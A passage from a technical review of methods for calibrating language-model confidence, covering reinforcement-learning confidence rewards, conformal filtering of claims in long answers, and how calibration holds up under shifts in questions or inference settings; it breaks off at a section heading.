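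These results come from one model, one dataset and one set of training settings, which Turtel and colleagues did not tune for each rule. But they show that calibration can improve greatly in only 200 training steps, and that the choice among the common rules matters less than avoiding an unsuitable one.

A calibration gap remains even without reinforcement learning. *SanSi* trains models directly on the sum of the log and Brier losses for questions with listed options. The options are fixed, so the model cannot improve its score by writing a bad answer, and there is no sampling noise in the reward. Even so, ECE on the test questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. Over half of those questions came from sources absent from the training data. The paper's main model runs the same layers up to eight times before the final answer, and training applies the proper loss after every pass. ECE was 0.082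 after three passes and 0.093 after eight, because confidence kept rising after the answers had settled.

### Separate signals for the answer and the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced another way to protect accuracy, called DCPO, which keeps the calibration reward away from the answer. Only correctness affects the update for the reasoning and answer, so a deliberate error gets no reward there, whatever the calibration reward is.

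Ma and colleagues argue for the separation by proving that, for an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy conflicts with the one that lowers calibration error. Right answers usually carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more frequent also raises average confidence, which is already too high. This result challenges Damani and colleagues' claim that a single reward can improve accuracy and calibration together, but it does not contradict their theorem, which describes the best policy and not how training reaches it.

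The proof also treats accuracy, which confidence should match, as fixed, although the update is raising it. Suppose a model is right half the time and has an average confidence of 0.95 in its right answers and 0.85 in its wrong ones. Its overall average confidence is 0.90, which exceeds its accuracy by 0.40. If accuracy rises to 60%, average confidence rises only to 0.91 and the gap falls to 0.31. More generally, moving probability from wrong answers to right ones cannot raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. A combined reward therefore need not produce the conflict that Ma and colleagues prove.

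Their experiments provide better support. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks. The table shows stated confidence for the correctness-only model.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO was 4.3 points more accurate than RLCR, with only slightly better calibration. RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than the correctness-only model when that model did not have to state a confidence (60.4%), but only 0.9 points less accurate when it did. RLCR fell furthest behind DCPO on hard problems. The two matched on MATH-500, at 90.2%, but on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, RLCR got 32.8% right and DCPO 41.6%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this is a difference of about three problems.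 On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, RLCR solved 26.7% and DCPO 31.4%, with nearly equal ECEs.

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with RLCR on HotpotQA and mathematics, and Tan and colleagues found a loss of one or two points on DeepMath. These results suggest that RLCR lowers accuracy only slightly on problems the model can often solve and may lower it by several points on harder ones.

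Part of the difference may come from the training algorithm. Ma and colleagues used a version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation. They report that RLCR's confidences collapsed towards extreme values, as Bereket and Leskovec's analysis would predict. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model used the whole range of confidences.

DCPO has a weakness in its calibration reward, which is minus the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target mixes the answer's own correctness, 1 or 0, with the share of right answers in the group. The group share makes training steadier, and the answer's own correctness helps the model distinguish good answers from bad ones. Removing the group share from the target lowered DCPO's accuracy to 58.7%, and removing individual correctness raised its ECE to 0.209.

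Tan and colleagues point out that a reward based on absolute distance is not proper. Suppose 70% of a group's answers are right, the model cannot tell which, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. The average distance is smallest at the more common target, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.85, although the true probability is 0.7. Squaring the distance would remove this distortion, because the average squared distance is smallest at the average target, which is 0.7. Ma and colleagues' guarantee for separate training assumes a strictly proper rule, so it does not cover the reward they used. The distortion matters less when a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and DCPO's AUROC was 0.91 on the 2024 AIME problems.

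## Can the methods handle long answers made of many claims?

Most of the results so far come from questions with one short answer, which a grader can mark right or wrong. A biography or a legal summary may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. A reader given a single confidence score for the whole text can't tell which claims to check. If that score is the probability that every claim is right, it will also be low for almost any long text. With 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

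Giving each claim its own probability helps, but claims are rarely independent. If two claims each have a probability of 0.8, the chance that both are right could be anything from 0.6 (if their errors never coincide) to 0.8 (if they always do). In a chain of reasoning, one early mistake can undermine every later step.

Conformal methods handle long answers by deleting claims until the remaining text is probably free of errors. Methods based on scoring rules keep the claims and train the model to express how likely each one is to be true.

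### Deleting doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the fact that a less specific answer is easier to get right. Asked where Abraham Lincoln was born, a model might name a farm, a town and a state. If it leaves out the farm, more birthplaces fit the answer. We can therefore treat an answer as a prediction set containing every statement that implies it. The answer is correct exactly when this set contains the truth. An empty answer makes no claims and always counts as correct, so deleting enough claims will always reach the target rate of correct answers.

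The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the model's answer to each calibration question into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the share of other sampled answers that contain it.
3. Check the claims and find each answer's safe threshold, the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims.
4. Sort the safe thresholds and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the final threshold.
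5. In a new answer, delete every claim whose score is not above the final threshold.

Suppose a model writes this short biography of the physicist Lise Meitner:

| Claim | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Vienna | Yes | 0.95 |
| She worked with Otto Hahn in Berlin | Yes | 0.90 |
| She fled Germany in 1938 | Yes | 0.80 |
| A chemical element bears her name | Yes | 0.70 |
| She shared the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | No | 0.60 |
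| She died in Cambridge in 1968 | Yes | 0.50 |

If this were a calibration answer, its safe threshold would be 0.60, the score of the false claim about the prize, which Hahn received alone. Suppose instead that it is a new answer, and that the developer has 99 calibration biographies and wants 80% of texts to be free of errors. The final threshold is the 80th smallest safe threshold. If that is 0.75, the filter removes the error and two true claims, and the user receives only the first three claims.

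The rank argument for conformal prediction applies to the safe thresholds, so at least 80% of new biographies will contain no false claims after filtering. The others will still contain at least one false claim that scores above the threshold.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4. It kept most of the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on questions people had typed into a search engine, and from 75% to 95% on competition mathematics.

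Weaker models lost many more of their correct claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues filtered texts on eight topics with a target of 80%, and the filter removed about 82% of the correct claims by Mistral-7B and 81% of those by Gemma-3-12B, mainly because the scores did not separate true claims from false ones well. On Mistral's texts, the best of six scores had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.36 for finding false claims, compared with 0.19 for a random score. When false claims often score as high as true ones, a threshold strict enough to remove the false ones also removes most of the true ones.

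As with inventions and landmarks, the single threshold worked better for some topics than for others. For Gemma's texts, 88% of the filtered answers about movies were free of errors, compared with 65% of those about artworks. The prompt-based adjustment described earlier brought all eight topics to between 78% and 81%, with about the same number of deletions overall.

The target also gets harder to meet as texts get longer, because a single false claim makes the whole text a failure. If errors were independent, each claim would have to be right 98.9% of the time for 80% of 20-claim texts to contain no errors.

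### When one step depends on another

Deleting claims separately can remove a step that a later one depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must find p + q, given that the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on one line. The model wrote two expressions for the slope, set them equal and correctly found that p is 8, but then made an arithmetic error in finding q. The ordinary filter deleted the incorrect steps and also the second expression for the slope, so the next step, which began "Setting these equal", had only one expression before it.

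Their method requires coherent factuality, meaning that each step it keeps must follow from the question, accepted facts and the steps before it. GPT-4o first lists which earlier steps each step depends on. At every possible cut-off, the method removes the doubtful steps and then any step that depends on a removed one. It calibrates the cut-off on these coherent versions, so the conformal guarantee applies to this stricter standard.

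On competition mathematics, 90% of the filtered solutions met this standard while keeping close to 80% of the original steps. Running the ordinary filter first and then deleting the unsupported steps was less efficient, because it often exceeded the requested reliability and so deleted more steps than necessary.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues also gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The model's original error rate was 28%. With a target of 95%, the error rate fell to 10% when the model started from coherent solutions, but only to 26% when it started from solutions left by the ordinary filter. The missing premises therefore made a difference, at least to a model completing the solutions.

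The method needs a reliable list of which claims depend on which others. GPT-4o did not reliably produce one for longer solutions, and its lists for biographies were nonsensical and sometimes circular. The facts of a person's life mostly do not follow from one another, so ordinary claim filtering suits biographies better.

A more serious problem is that deleting one early step removes everything that depends on it. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that coherent filtering kept an average of only 17% of the steps on one question set, and many answers lost every step. Their method instead checks the solution as it is built. A learned score estimates the risk that the partial solution contains an error, and the process stops when the score crosses a calibrated threshold. They add a penalty for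 each step, large enough that the score should never fall as the solution grows. They report that the method improved accuracy on later reasoning tasks by an average of 18.77%.

Wang and colleagues also offer the opposite guarantee: at a chosen rate, the solution includes every true step, though some false ones may remain. This could suit a reader who plans to check every step and mainly wants to avoid missing a true one.

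### Training the scorer through the filter

Scoring a step by how often it appears in other samples penalises correct but unusual reasoning. Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore train a model to do the scoring. Their method, Differentiable Coherent Factuality, applies logistic regression to 30 features of each step, including how often it recurs, where it comes in the solution, how it connects to other steps and whether it fits its premises.

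The training maximises the number of true claims that pass the filter. Like the conformal training described earlier, it replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth one. A step's chance of passing is the geometric mean of its own score and those of its premises, so a step with a score of 0.9 whose only premise has 0.1 gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. Smooth approximations also replace the final quantile and the search for each solution's safe threshold. Hittesdorf and colleagues prove that the smooth version approaches the original filter as the approximations become sharper. After training, they use the original filter with the new scores, which preserves the guarantee.

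They tested the method on 202 competition problems from MATH, which average 7.3 claims per solution, and on 710 problems from FELM, which average 4.0 and cover reasoning, mathematics, science and world knowledge. The table compares the trained score with the hand-made score used by Rubin-Toles and colleagues.

| Target | MATH claims kept, hand-made | Trained | FELM claims kept, hand-made | Trained |
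|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.73 | 1.76 | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| 95% | 1.44 | 2.31 | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| 92% | 2.31 | 3.69 | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 5.99 | 68.9% | 71.2% |

The trained filter's largest gains over the hand-made score came at strict targets, where the hand-made score kept very little. On MATH, at the 97% target, the trained filter kept 1.76 claims compared with 0.73, a gain of 141%, and 96.6% of its solutions were free of errors. On FELM, at a 99% target, it kept 17.9% of claims compared with 11.1%, a gain of 61%. At FELM targets from 92% to 94%, the hand-made score kept more claims than the trained filter.

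Hittesdorf and colleagues state that filtering with hand-made scores can remove up to 60% of the true claims, but their counts imply a larger loss. Since 81% of the MATH solutions were entirely correct, a filter that kept 0.73 of 7.3 claims per solution must have removed close to 90% of the true ones. Even the trained filter left fewer than two claims per solution at that target, which is rarely enough to follow the mathematics.

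Training through the filter mattered, since an ordinary classifier trained on the same features to recognise correct claims kept almost none at strict targets. But much of the gain came from one feature, the number of other steps a step connects to. Filtering on that feature alone kept 1.60 claims at the 97% target and 4.18 at 90%.

One correct 12-step solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. The model rarely used them in other samples, so the hand-made score removed all 12 steps, while the trained score kept nine. Another solution contained a false claim that appeared in all five other samples. The hand-made score kept the whole solution, but the trained score rejected it, partly because the claim had no premises. This success depended on the argument's structure, and Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on reasoning that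 is well organised but wrong.

The MATH results also rest on few errors, since only about 38 of the 202 solutions contained one. At targets of 98% and 99%, the trained filter rejected every claim.

### Useful answers and empty ones

A filter can meet its factuality target by returning nothing, so *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds measures of usefulness. It studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives reference documents along with the question, and assumes that these documents always contain the information needed.

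The usual measure, empirical factuality, is the share of filtered answers with no false claims, and it counts empty answers as correct. Chen and colleagues add four others:

- **Non-empty rate:** the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- **Non-vacuous empirical factuality:** the share of non-empty answers with no false claims.
- **Sufficient correctness:** the share of answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question.
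- **Conditional sufficient correctness:** the same share among questions where the unfiltered answer contained enough information, which isolates the damage done by the filter.

Suppose a filter removes every claim from 60 of 100 answers, and 30 of the other 40 have no false claims. Empirical factuality is 90% because empty answers count as factual, but only 75% of the non-empty answers are free of false claims.

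Chen and colleagues tested biographies, mathematics problems and search-engine questions. At strict targets, every scoring method they tried kept few of the true claims, and many answers became empty or too short to be useful. Sufficient correctness was generally lower than conditional sufficient correctness, so some failures came from original answers that lacked information, which a filter cannot add. Giving the model good references improved usefulness more than filtering did. With a reference, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 at writing biographies of little-known people.

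The guarantee also covers only errors as defined by the labels. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to label whether the references supported each claim. On 200 biography claims, its labels matched those of two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, while the students' labels matched each other 73% of the time, so the model agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. But a text that is 90% likely to have no errors according to GPT-5-nano could easily contain a claim that a particular reader would reject.

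### Changed calibration data and planted errors

Chen and colleagues next calibrated the filter on claims by GPT-4 and used it on claims by much smaller models. Factuality often fell below the target, especially on mathematics. With Qwen3-4B, the filter still met the target when it used some entailment scores, which measure whether the reference supports a claim, but it deleted many more true claims. These scores did worse with Llama-3.2-3B, so they are not a general solution. A developer who changes the underlying model should expect to collect new labelled answers, even for the same type of question.

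Chen and colleagues also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote each replacement from the question and the reference, and they kept it only if the model rated the error as one it could have made. Factuality fell sharply as the number of planted errors grew. On mathematics, it dropped rapidly even at 10%, perhaps because changing one number can make a step wrong without making it look suspicious.

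This is a harsh test, because the calibration answers contained no such errors and the replacements were meant to be hard to detect. When Chen and colleagues planted the same proportion of errors in the calibration answers, factuality returned to the target, but the filter left far more answers empty. When they planted fewer errors in the calibration answers than in the test answers, the filter still missed the target. Calibration can make the filter stricter, but it cannot make the score detect errors it currently misses.

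### Small verifiers

Larger Llama models were better at scoring claims, but Qwen3-0.6B did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. Asking the scorer for a number worked better than asking for true or false, and averaging several responses helped. Asking it to reason step by step did not reliably help.

On biographies, an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters matched or beat the language models as a scorer. Chen and colleagues say it needs over 100 times less computation, but by their own estimates the reduction is smaller for the models they used. For the same number of tokens, the classifier needs about 1/29 of the computation of gpt-oss-20b and 1/67 of that of Qwen3-8B. The reduction exceeds 100-fold only in comparison with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, where it is about 300-fold.

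The classifier's success also depended on the reference text. It checks whether a document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so the result doesn't extend to answers written from memory. On mathematics, where the references gave only background knowledge, the language models kept more true claims than the classifier did.

### Rewarding what a reader can predict

Scoring rules need a forecast and an outcome, and a paragraph provides neither directly. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) get both from a reader, who reads the text and is later asked to give a probability for each possible answer to a related question. They define the model that wrote the text as linguistically calibrated if these forecasts are calibrated. For example, if a model writes clinical notes, the diagnoses that doctors consider 60% likely after reading them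 should be right 60% of the time.

The reward is the log of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. Suppose a patient has condition A with probability 0.8 and condition B otherwise. The model might write one of three notes:

| What the note says | Reader's probability for A | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| A is 80% likely | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Nothing about the diagnosis | 0.50 | −0.69 |
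| The patient has A | 0.99 | −0.93 |

The honest note receives the highest reward. Leaving out the diagnosis also lowers the reward, which discourages the empty answers that satisfy a conformal filter.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. For the first, they sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another language model summarize them in one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflected how many samples made each claim. If 90% of the samples identified a band as Alt-J and 5% as Blur, the summary would express high confidence in Alt-J and mention Blur as unlikely. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write confidence statements of this kind.

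The second stage is reinforcement learning. Band and colleagues took questions from an existing dataset and turned each into a request for a paragraph on its subject. The model wrote the paragraph, a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to the original question, and the model received the forecast's log score as its reward. Because this stage scores forecasts against the right answers, it can correct a misconception that most samples share.

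In tests with both people and language models as readers, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than versions of Llama fine-tuned for factual accuracy, while being similarly accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, none of which were in the training data. These results are encouraging for text that no one had to split into claims, but they come from one small model released in 2023.

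Calibration in this sense depends on the reader. One person may take "I am fairly sure" to mean 70% and another 90%, so the same paragraph can be calibrated for the first and misleading for the second. The reward also depends only on the parts of the paragraph relevant to the question. If a paragraph about a scientist gets her birthplace wrong but the question is about her discoveries, the error does not lower the reward.

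*LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence in each sentence of a long factual text. A scoring rule fits this format well because a fact-checker can mark each sentence separately. *LoVeC* reports better calibration and greater speed than earlier methods for long texts, and the benefits extended to unfamiliar datasets and short answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the experiments did not cover code, translation or specialised fields such as law.

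A sentence can still be too large a unit for one confidence score. Rubashevskii and colleagues give the example "Paris is the capital of France and was founded in the 3rd century ...", which combines a fact nearly everyone knows with a much less certain one. A confidence of 0.6 for the whole sentence might lead a reader to doubt both.

### What Bayesian averaging could add

Bayesian methods could help with the dependence between claims. Suppose two adapters are equally plausible, and one gives each of two related claims a probability of 0.9 while the other gives each 0.1. If the claims are independent within each adapter, the probability that both are right is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41. Multiplying the claims' average probabilities of 0.5 would give only 0.25. The joint probability is higher because the adapter that gives one claim a high probability also gives the other a high probability.

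A developer could sample a text from each of several adapters, count how many of the texts contain each claim, and use that count as the score in a conformal filter. It is not yet known whether this would identify false claims better than repeated samples from a single adapter. None of the six scores that Rubashevskii and colleagues compared averages over a posterior. Lin and colleagues' experiments with written mathematics and Zhang and colleagues' test on short trivia answers come closest, but neither group tested how well averaging finds false claims in a long factual text.

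Long answers would also take more compute than multiple-choice questions, because every adapter has to generate a full text and the claims then have to be matched across texts.

### A shorter text or a marked one

With the Meitner biography, a conformal filter leaves three true claims and removes any mention of the Nobel Prize. A model trained to express its confidence might keep all six claims and give a 60% probability that she shared the prize. The filtered version is safer for someone who will copy the text without checking it. The version with the probability contains an error, but the 60% shows the reader what to look up, and the text keeps the element named after her and the place where she died.

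The two versions also differ in who chooses the acceptable risk. With the filter, the developer sets the target before anyone reads the text, and the same threshold applies to a casual reader and to a lawyer preparing an appeal. With marked claims, the lawyer could check every claim marked below 95%, while the casual reader could ignore only the least certain ones. This works only if the marks are accurate, which training does not guarantee. The filter's guarantee holds even when its scores are poor.

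A conformal method can also mark text instead of cutting it. Quach and colleagues build sets of answers and also identify phrases or sentences within them that are each correct at a chosen rate. A developer could mark these parts as verified to that standard and leave the rest visible but unmarked, so a reader would still see the claim about the prize and know to check it.

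## Does calibration hold when the questions change?

Calibration depends on both the model and the questions, so the same model can be calibrated on one set of questions and badly miscalibrated on another.

### One spam filter at two firms

Suppose a spam filter gives suspicious-looking messages an 80% probability of being spam and ordinary-looking ones 20%. Two firms use the filter, and each receives 1,000 messages. Half of firm A's messages are spam, compared with a tenth of firm B's. At both firms, 80% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate mail look suspicious.

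| Firm | Filter's probability | Messages | Spam | Share that is spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| A | 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| B | 0.8 | 260 | 80 | 31% |
| B | 0.2 | 740 | 20 | 3% |

The filter is perfectly calibrated at firm A but has an ECE of 0.26 at firm B. It ranks messages equally well at both firms, giving a random spam message a higher probability than a random legitimate one 80% of the time (counting ties as half), regardless of how much spam there is.

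If firm B knows its share of spam, it can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule. The odds of spam are 1 to 1 at firm A and 1 to 9 at firm B, so firm B divides the filter's odds by 9. A suspicious message's odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 0.31. This works only because spam looks the same at both firms. If firm B's spam were written in a different style, firm B would need labelled messages of its own.

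### What each method assumes

A scoring-rule reward is an average over the training questions, so stating the true probability is optimal only on those questions. Two models that give the same confidences on the training questions earn the same reward, even if their confidences differ on other questions.

The proof of conformal coverage assumes that the calibration questions and users' questions are exchangeable. If users ask harder questions than the developer collected, the right answer's nonconformity score will tend to rank near the top of the calibration scores, and the prediction set will omit that answer more often than the stated error rate.

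Bayesian averaging accounts for uncertainty about the parameters but assumes that the prior and likelihood are correct. If all the plausible adapters share a mistaken assumption, their predictions on the new questions will agree and the average will be confidently wrong. In the tests on unfamiliar exam subjects described earlier, averaging helped, but usually no more than temperature scaling did.

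### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Whether calibration trained with scoring rules holds on new questions depends on what a model learns from being scored. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this in ten open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They used five multiple-choice datasets, one on medicine and two each on science and arithmetic, where one version had four options per question and the other had ten. They tested the models on categories that were absent from training. For example, a model trained on surgery and pharmacology was tested on ophthalmology.

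Each model had to predict its accuracy before answering and without written reasoning. Accuracy here means the probability the original model gave to the correct option. Yax and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and a linear probe to minimise the squared error of this prediction. For a model that samples its answer from its option probabilities, this loss has the same optimum as the Brier score.

They also measured how concentrated those probabilities were:

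output consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Consistency is 0 when the model gives all options equal probability and 1 when it gives a single option all the probability. If a model gives one of four options 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is right. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is based on numbers the models wrote and the second on the probe's output. Correlation, like AUROC, does not measure calibration.

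The predictions tracked consistency more closely on some subjects and accuracy more closely on others. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical questions, they had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The medical predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. They never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the true accuracy was often close to zero.

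Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test was multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training set included multiplication by longer numbers and addition of one-digit numbers. The medical test topics were much further from anything in training. When models trained on arithmetic moved to science and medicine, their predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy.

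For individual questions too, predictions tended to be closer to accuracy when the test question resembled the training questions and closer to consistency when it did not. Distance from the training questions correlated with this difference at 0.49, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Part of the correlation may reflect the subject, because arithmetic is both the most uniform dataset and a different kind of task.

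The models learned to track consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later learned to predict their accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the test topics. Yax and colleagues then repeated the experiments with the probe halfway through the network, in case it had just been reading the option probabilities near the output. The predictions still tracked consistency, but on arithmetic they no longer tracked accuracy much better than they tracked consistency.

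A plausible explanation for these results is that a model can detect how concentrated its probabilities are on any question, even on a new subject, but can learn how often it is right on a subject only from marked answers to similar questions. On an unfamiliar subject, it therefore cannot tell a confident wrong answer from a confident right one. Training on a scoring rule would miss these errors, just as repeated sampling missed the unanimous wrong answers that Meyer and colleagues found.

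### Do confidence rewards transfer?

RLCR and Rewarding Doubt both improved confidence estimates on datasets that were not in their training data. This fits Yax and colleagues' results, because a model that had learned only to report how consistent its answers are would improve too. Consistency predicts correctness fairly well wherever the model is usually right, and the confidence a model states without such training is often hardly better than chance.

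Models trained with the reward methods may also detect more of their own errors than Yax and colleagues' models could. The reward-trained models state their confidence after answering, and those trained with RLCR write out reasoning before giving that confidence, which may reveal a mistake. Yax and colleagues used small models compressed to four bits, so larger ones may behave differently. A useful test would measure how well the reward methods separate right answers from errors that the model repeats in every sample.

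Other results show that the transfer is limited. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B, after RLCR training on mathematics, had 39.1% lower accuracy on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but only 9.7% lower average confidence. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's confidences were below 0.5, and it kept using a few high values after training. Fine-tuning the model before RLCR on responses whose confidence targets were spread evenly over the range made its average confidence follow each benchmark's difficulty more closely.

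Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, used a more practical measure. The model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the measure is the largest share of questions it can answer this way with at most 5% errors. A model trained with RLCR may do badly on this measure because it gives many answers the same high confidence. If more than 5% of the answers at its highest confidence level are wrong, no threshold will keep errors within the limit.

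The CARE method pools the answers to many questions and finds the confidence threshold that would meet each of several error limits. It then rewards the model when its confidence is above the threshold for a right answer or below it for a wrong one, and adds a reward for using varied confidence levels.

| Training data | Test data | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.8% | 42.4% |
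| Mathematics | Other subjects | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| HotpotQA | Unfamiliar datasets | 12.3% | 23.6% |

CARE kept its advantage on unfamiliar questions but lost most of its coverage. After training on mathematics, it was also less accurate than RLCR on other subjects (53.6% against 56.6%). The coverage measure uses the test answers to choose the threshold, so a developer who had to set one in advance could do worse. CARE also lacks the guarantee of a proper scoring rule. For any fixed threshold, if an answer is more likely right than wrong, the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 1, so CARE's confidence scores are better read as rankings than as probabilities.

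### Reweighting the calibration questions

Conformal prediction can adjust for a known change in the questions by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Ryan Tibshirani and other statisticians introduced this method, called weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. It weights each calibration question by a likelihood ratio, which is how common such questions are among the new ones divided by how common they are in the calibration set.

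Suppose 66 of 99 calibration questions are about history and 33 about science, while two thirds of users' questions are about science. Each science question then has a weight of 2 and each history question 0.5. A new science question also has a weight of 2, which makes the total 101. For 90% coverage, scores with a total weight of up to 10.1 can lie above the threshold. The new question's score is unknown, so its weight of 2 is counted toward this limit. The remaining 8.1 leaves room for four science questions or sixteen history questions above the threshold. If science questions are harder and so have higher scores, the weighting raises the threshold.

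The guarantee is exact when the developer knows the likelihood ratio and a given question has the same distribution of right answers in both settings. The spam example breaks the second condition, because a suspicious message is spam 80% of the time at firm A and 31% at firm B. Reweighting suspicious and ordinary messages would not correct this difference.

Reweighting also loses information. In the history and science example, the 99 weighted questions give about as much information as 66 equally weighted ones. If a new prompt is very unlike the calibration prompts, its own weight can exceed a tenth of the total, and a 90% set must then include every possible answer.

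For text, the likelihood ratio is unknown and hard to estimate. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones and use its odds to estimate the ratio. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which keeps one unusual prompt from making the prediction set contain every possible answer.

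This gives up the exact guarantee. Building on a 2023 result by Barber and other statisticians, Lin and colleagues prove instead that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ πᵢ × TVᵢ,

where πᵢ is calibration question i's share of the total weight. TVᵢ is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if question i and the new question swapped places. Under exchangeability, every distance is zero and the usual guarantee returns. If each distance is 0.05, a 90% target guarantees at least 85%. The distances depend on the right answers to the new questions, so the developer cannot calculate the bound in practice. It does show that weighting helps when the heavily weighted questions have scores that behave like the new ones.

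They tested the method on 16 open models by calibrating on one of 17 exam subjects and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model had pairs with coverage well below the 90% target, and for several models median coverage was below the target too. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and made the prediction sets modestly larger. It raised coverage most where ordinary coverage was lowest. The method needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new subject, so it cannot help with the first unfamiliar question a user asks.

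### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

If the right answers become known soon after the predictions, the developer can correct the threshold during use. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) describes the standard rule:

next threshold = threshold + η × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α at 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so one miss cancels out nine hits.

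Adding up the changes over T questions gives

share of misses = α + (final threshold − first threshold) / (ηT).

If the scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot move far outside that range, because above 1 the set includes everything and below 0 it includes nothing. The last term therefore shrinks as T grows. With η = 0.05 and 1,000 questions, it is at most about 0.02, so the share of misses is at most about 12%. This bound holds for any sequence of questions, exchangeable or not.

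The guarantee covers only the long-run average. After a sudden change of subject, the sets can miss repeatedly until the threshold adjusts. The method also relies on accurate feedback. If users reported only half of the misses, the rule would hold the reported rate near 10% while the true rate was about 20%.

Feedback can also be incomplete. Someone choosing from a list of suggested answers reveals the right one only if it is on the list. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies this case. When the list includes the right answer, the developer can work out how every other threshold would have done, but otherwise the right answer's score remains unknown. Many uses of language models, such as summarizing legal documents, provide even less feedback because nobody reports whether the output was accurate.

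### The same questions with different settings

Coverage can also fail when the questions stay the same, as it did when Chen and colleagues calibrated a filter on one model and used it on another. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) also kept the model the same. They changed only its temperature, which controls how sharply it favours likely answers, and its quantization, which saves memory by storing its parameters with fewer bits.

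They tested eight small models under 12 combinations of these settings. On MMLU-Pro, with a coverage target of 90% and the model running at a temperature of 0.5 with four-bit parameters, coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% for the worst combination.

For example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares each option's probability and then rescales the results to sum to one. If the options have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, the second falls to about 0.03. A set that includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15 would contain this option before the change but not after. The effect varied widely in the experiments, and some mismatches gave too much coverage.

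The simplest fix is to calibrate separately for every combination of settings and use the largest threshold. This guarantees the target for each combination the developer calibrated, but it makes the prediction sets larger. The guarantee does not apply if an operator later chooses a combination the developer did not calibrate.

### The dispute over Jev

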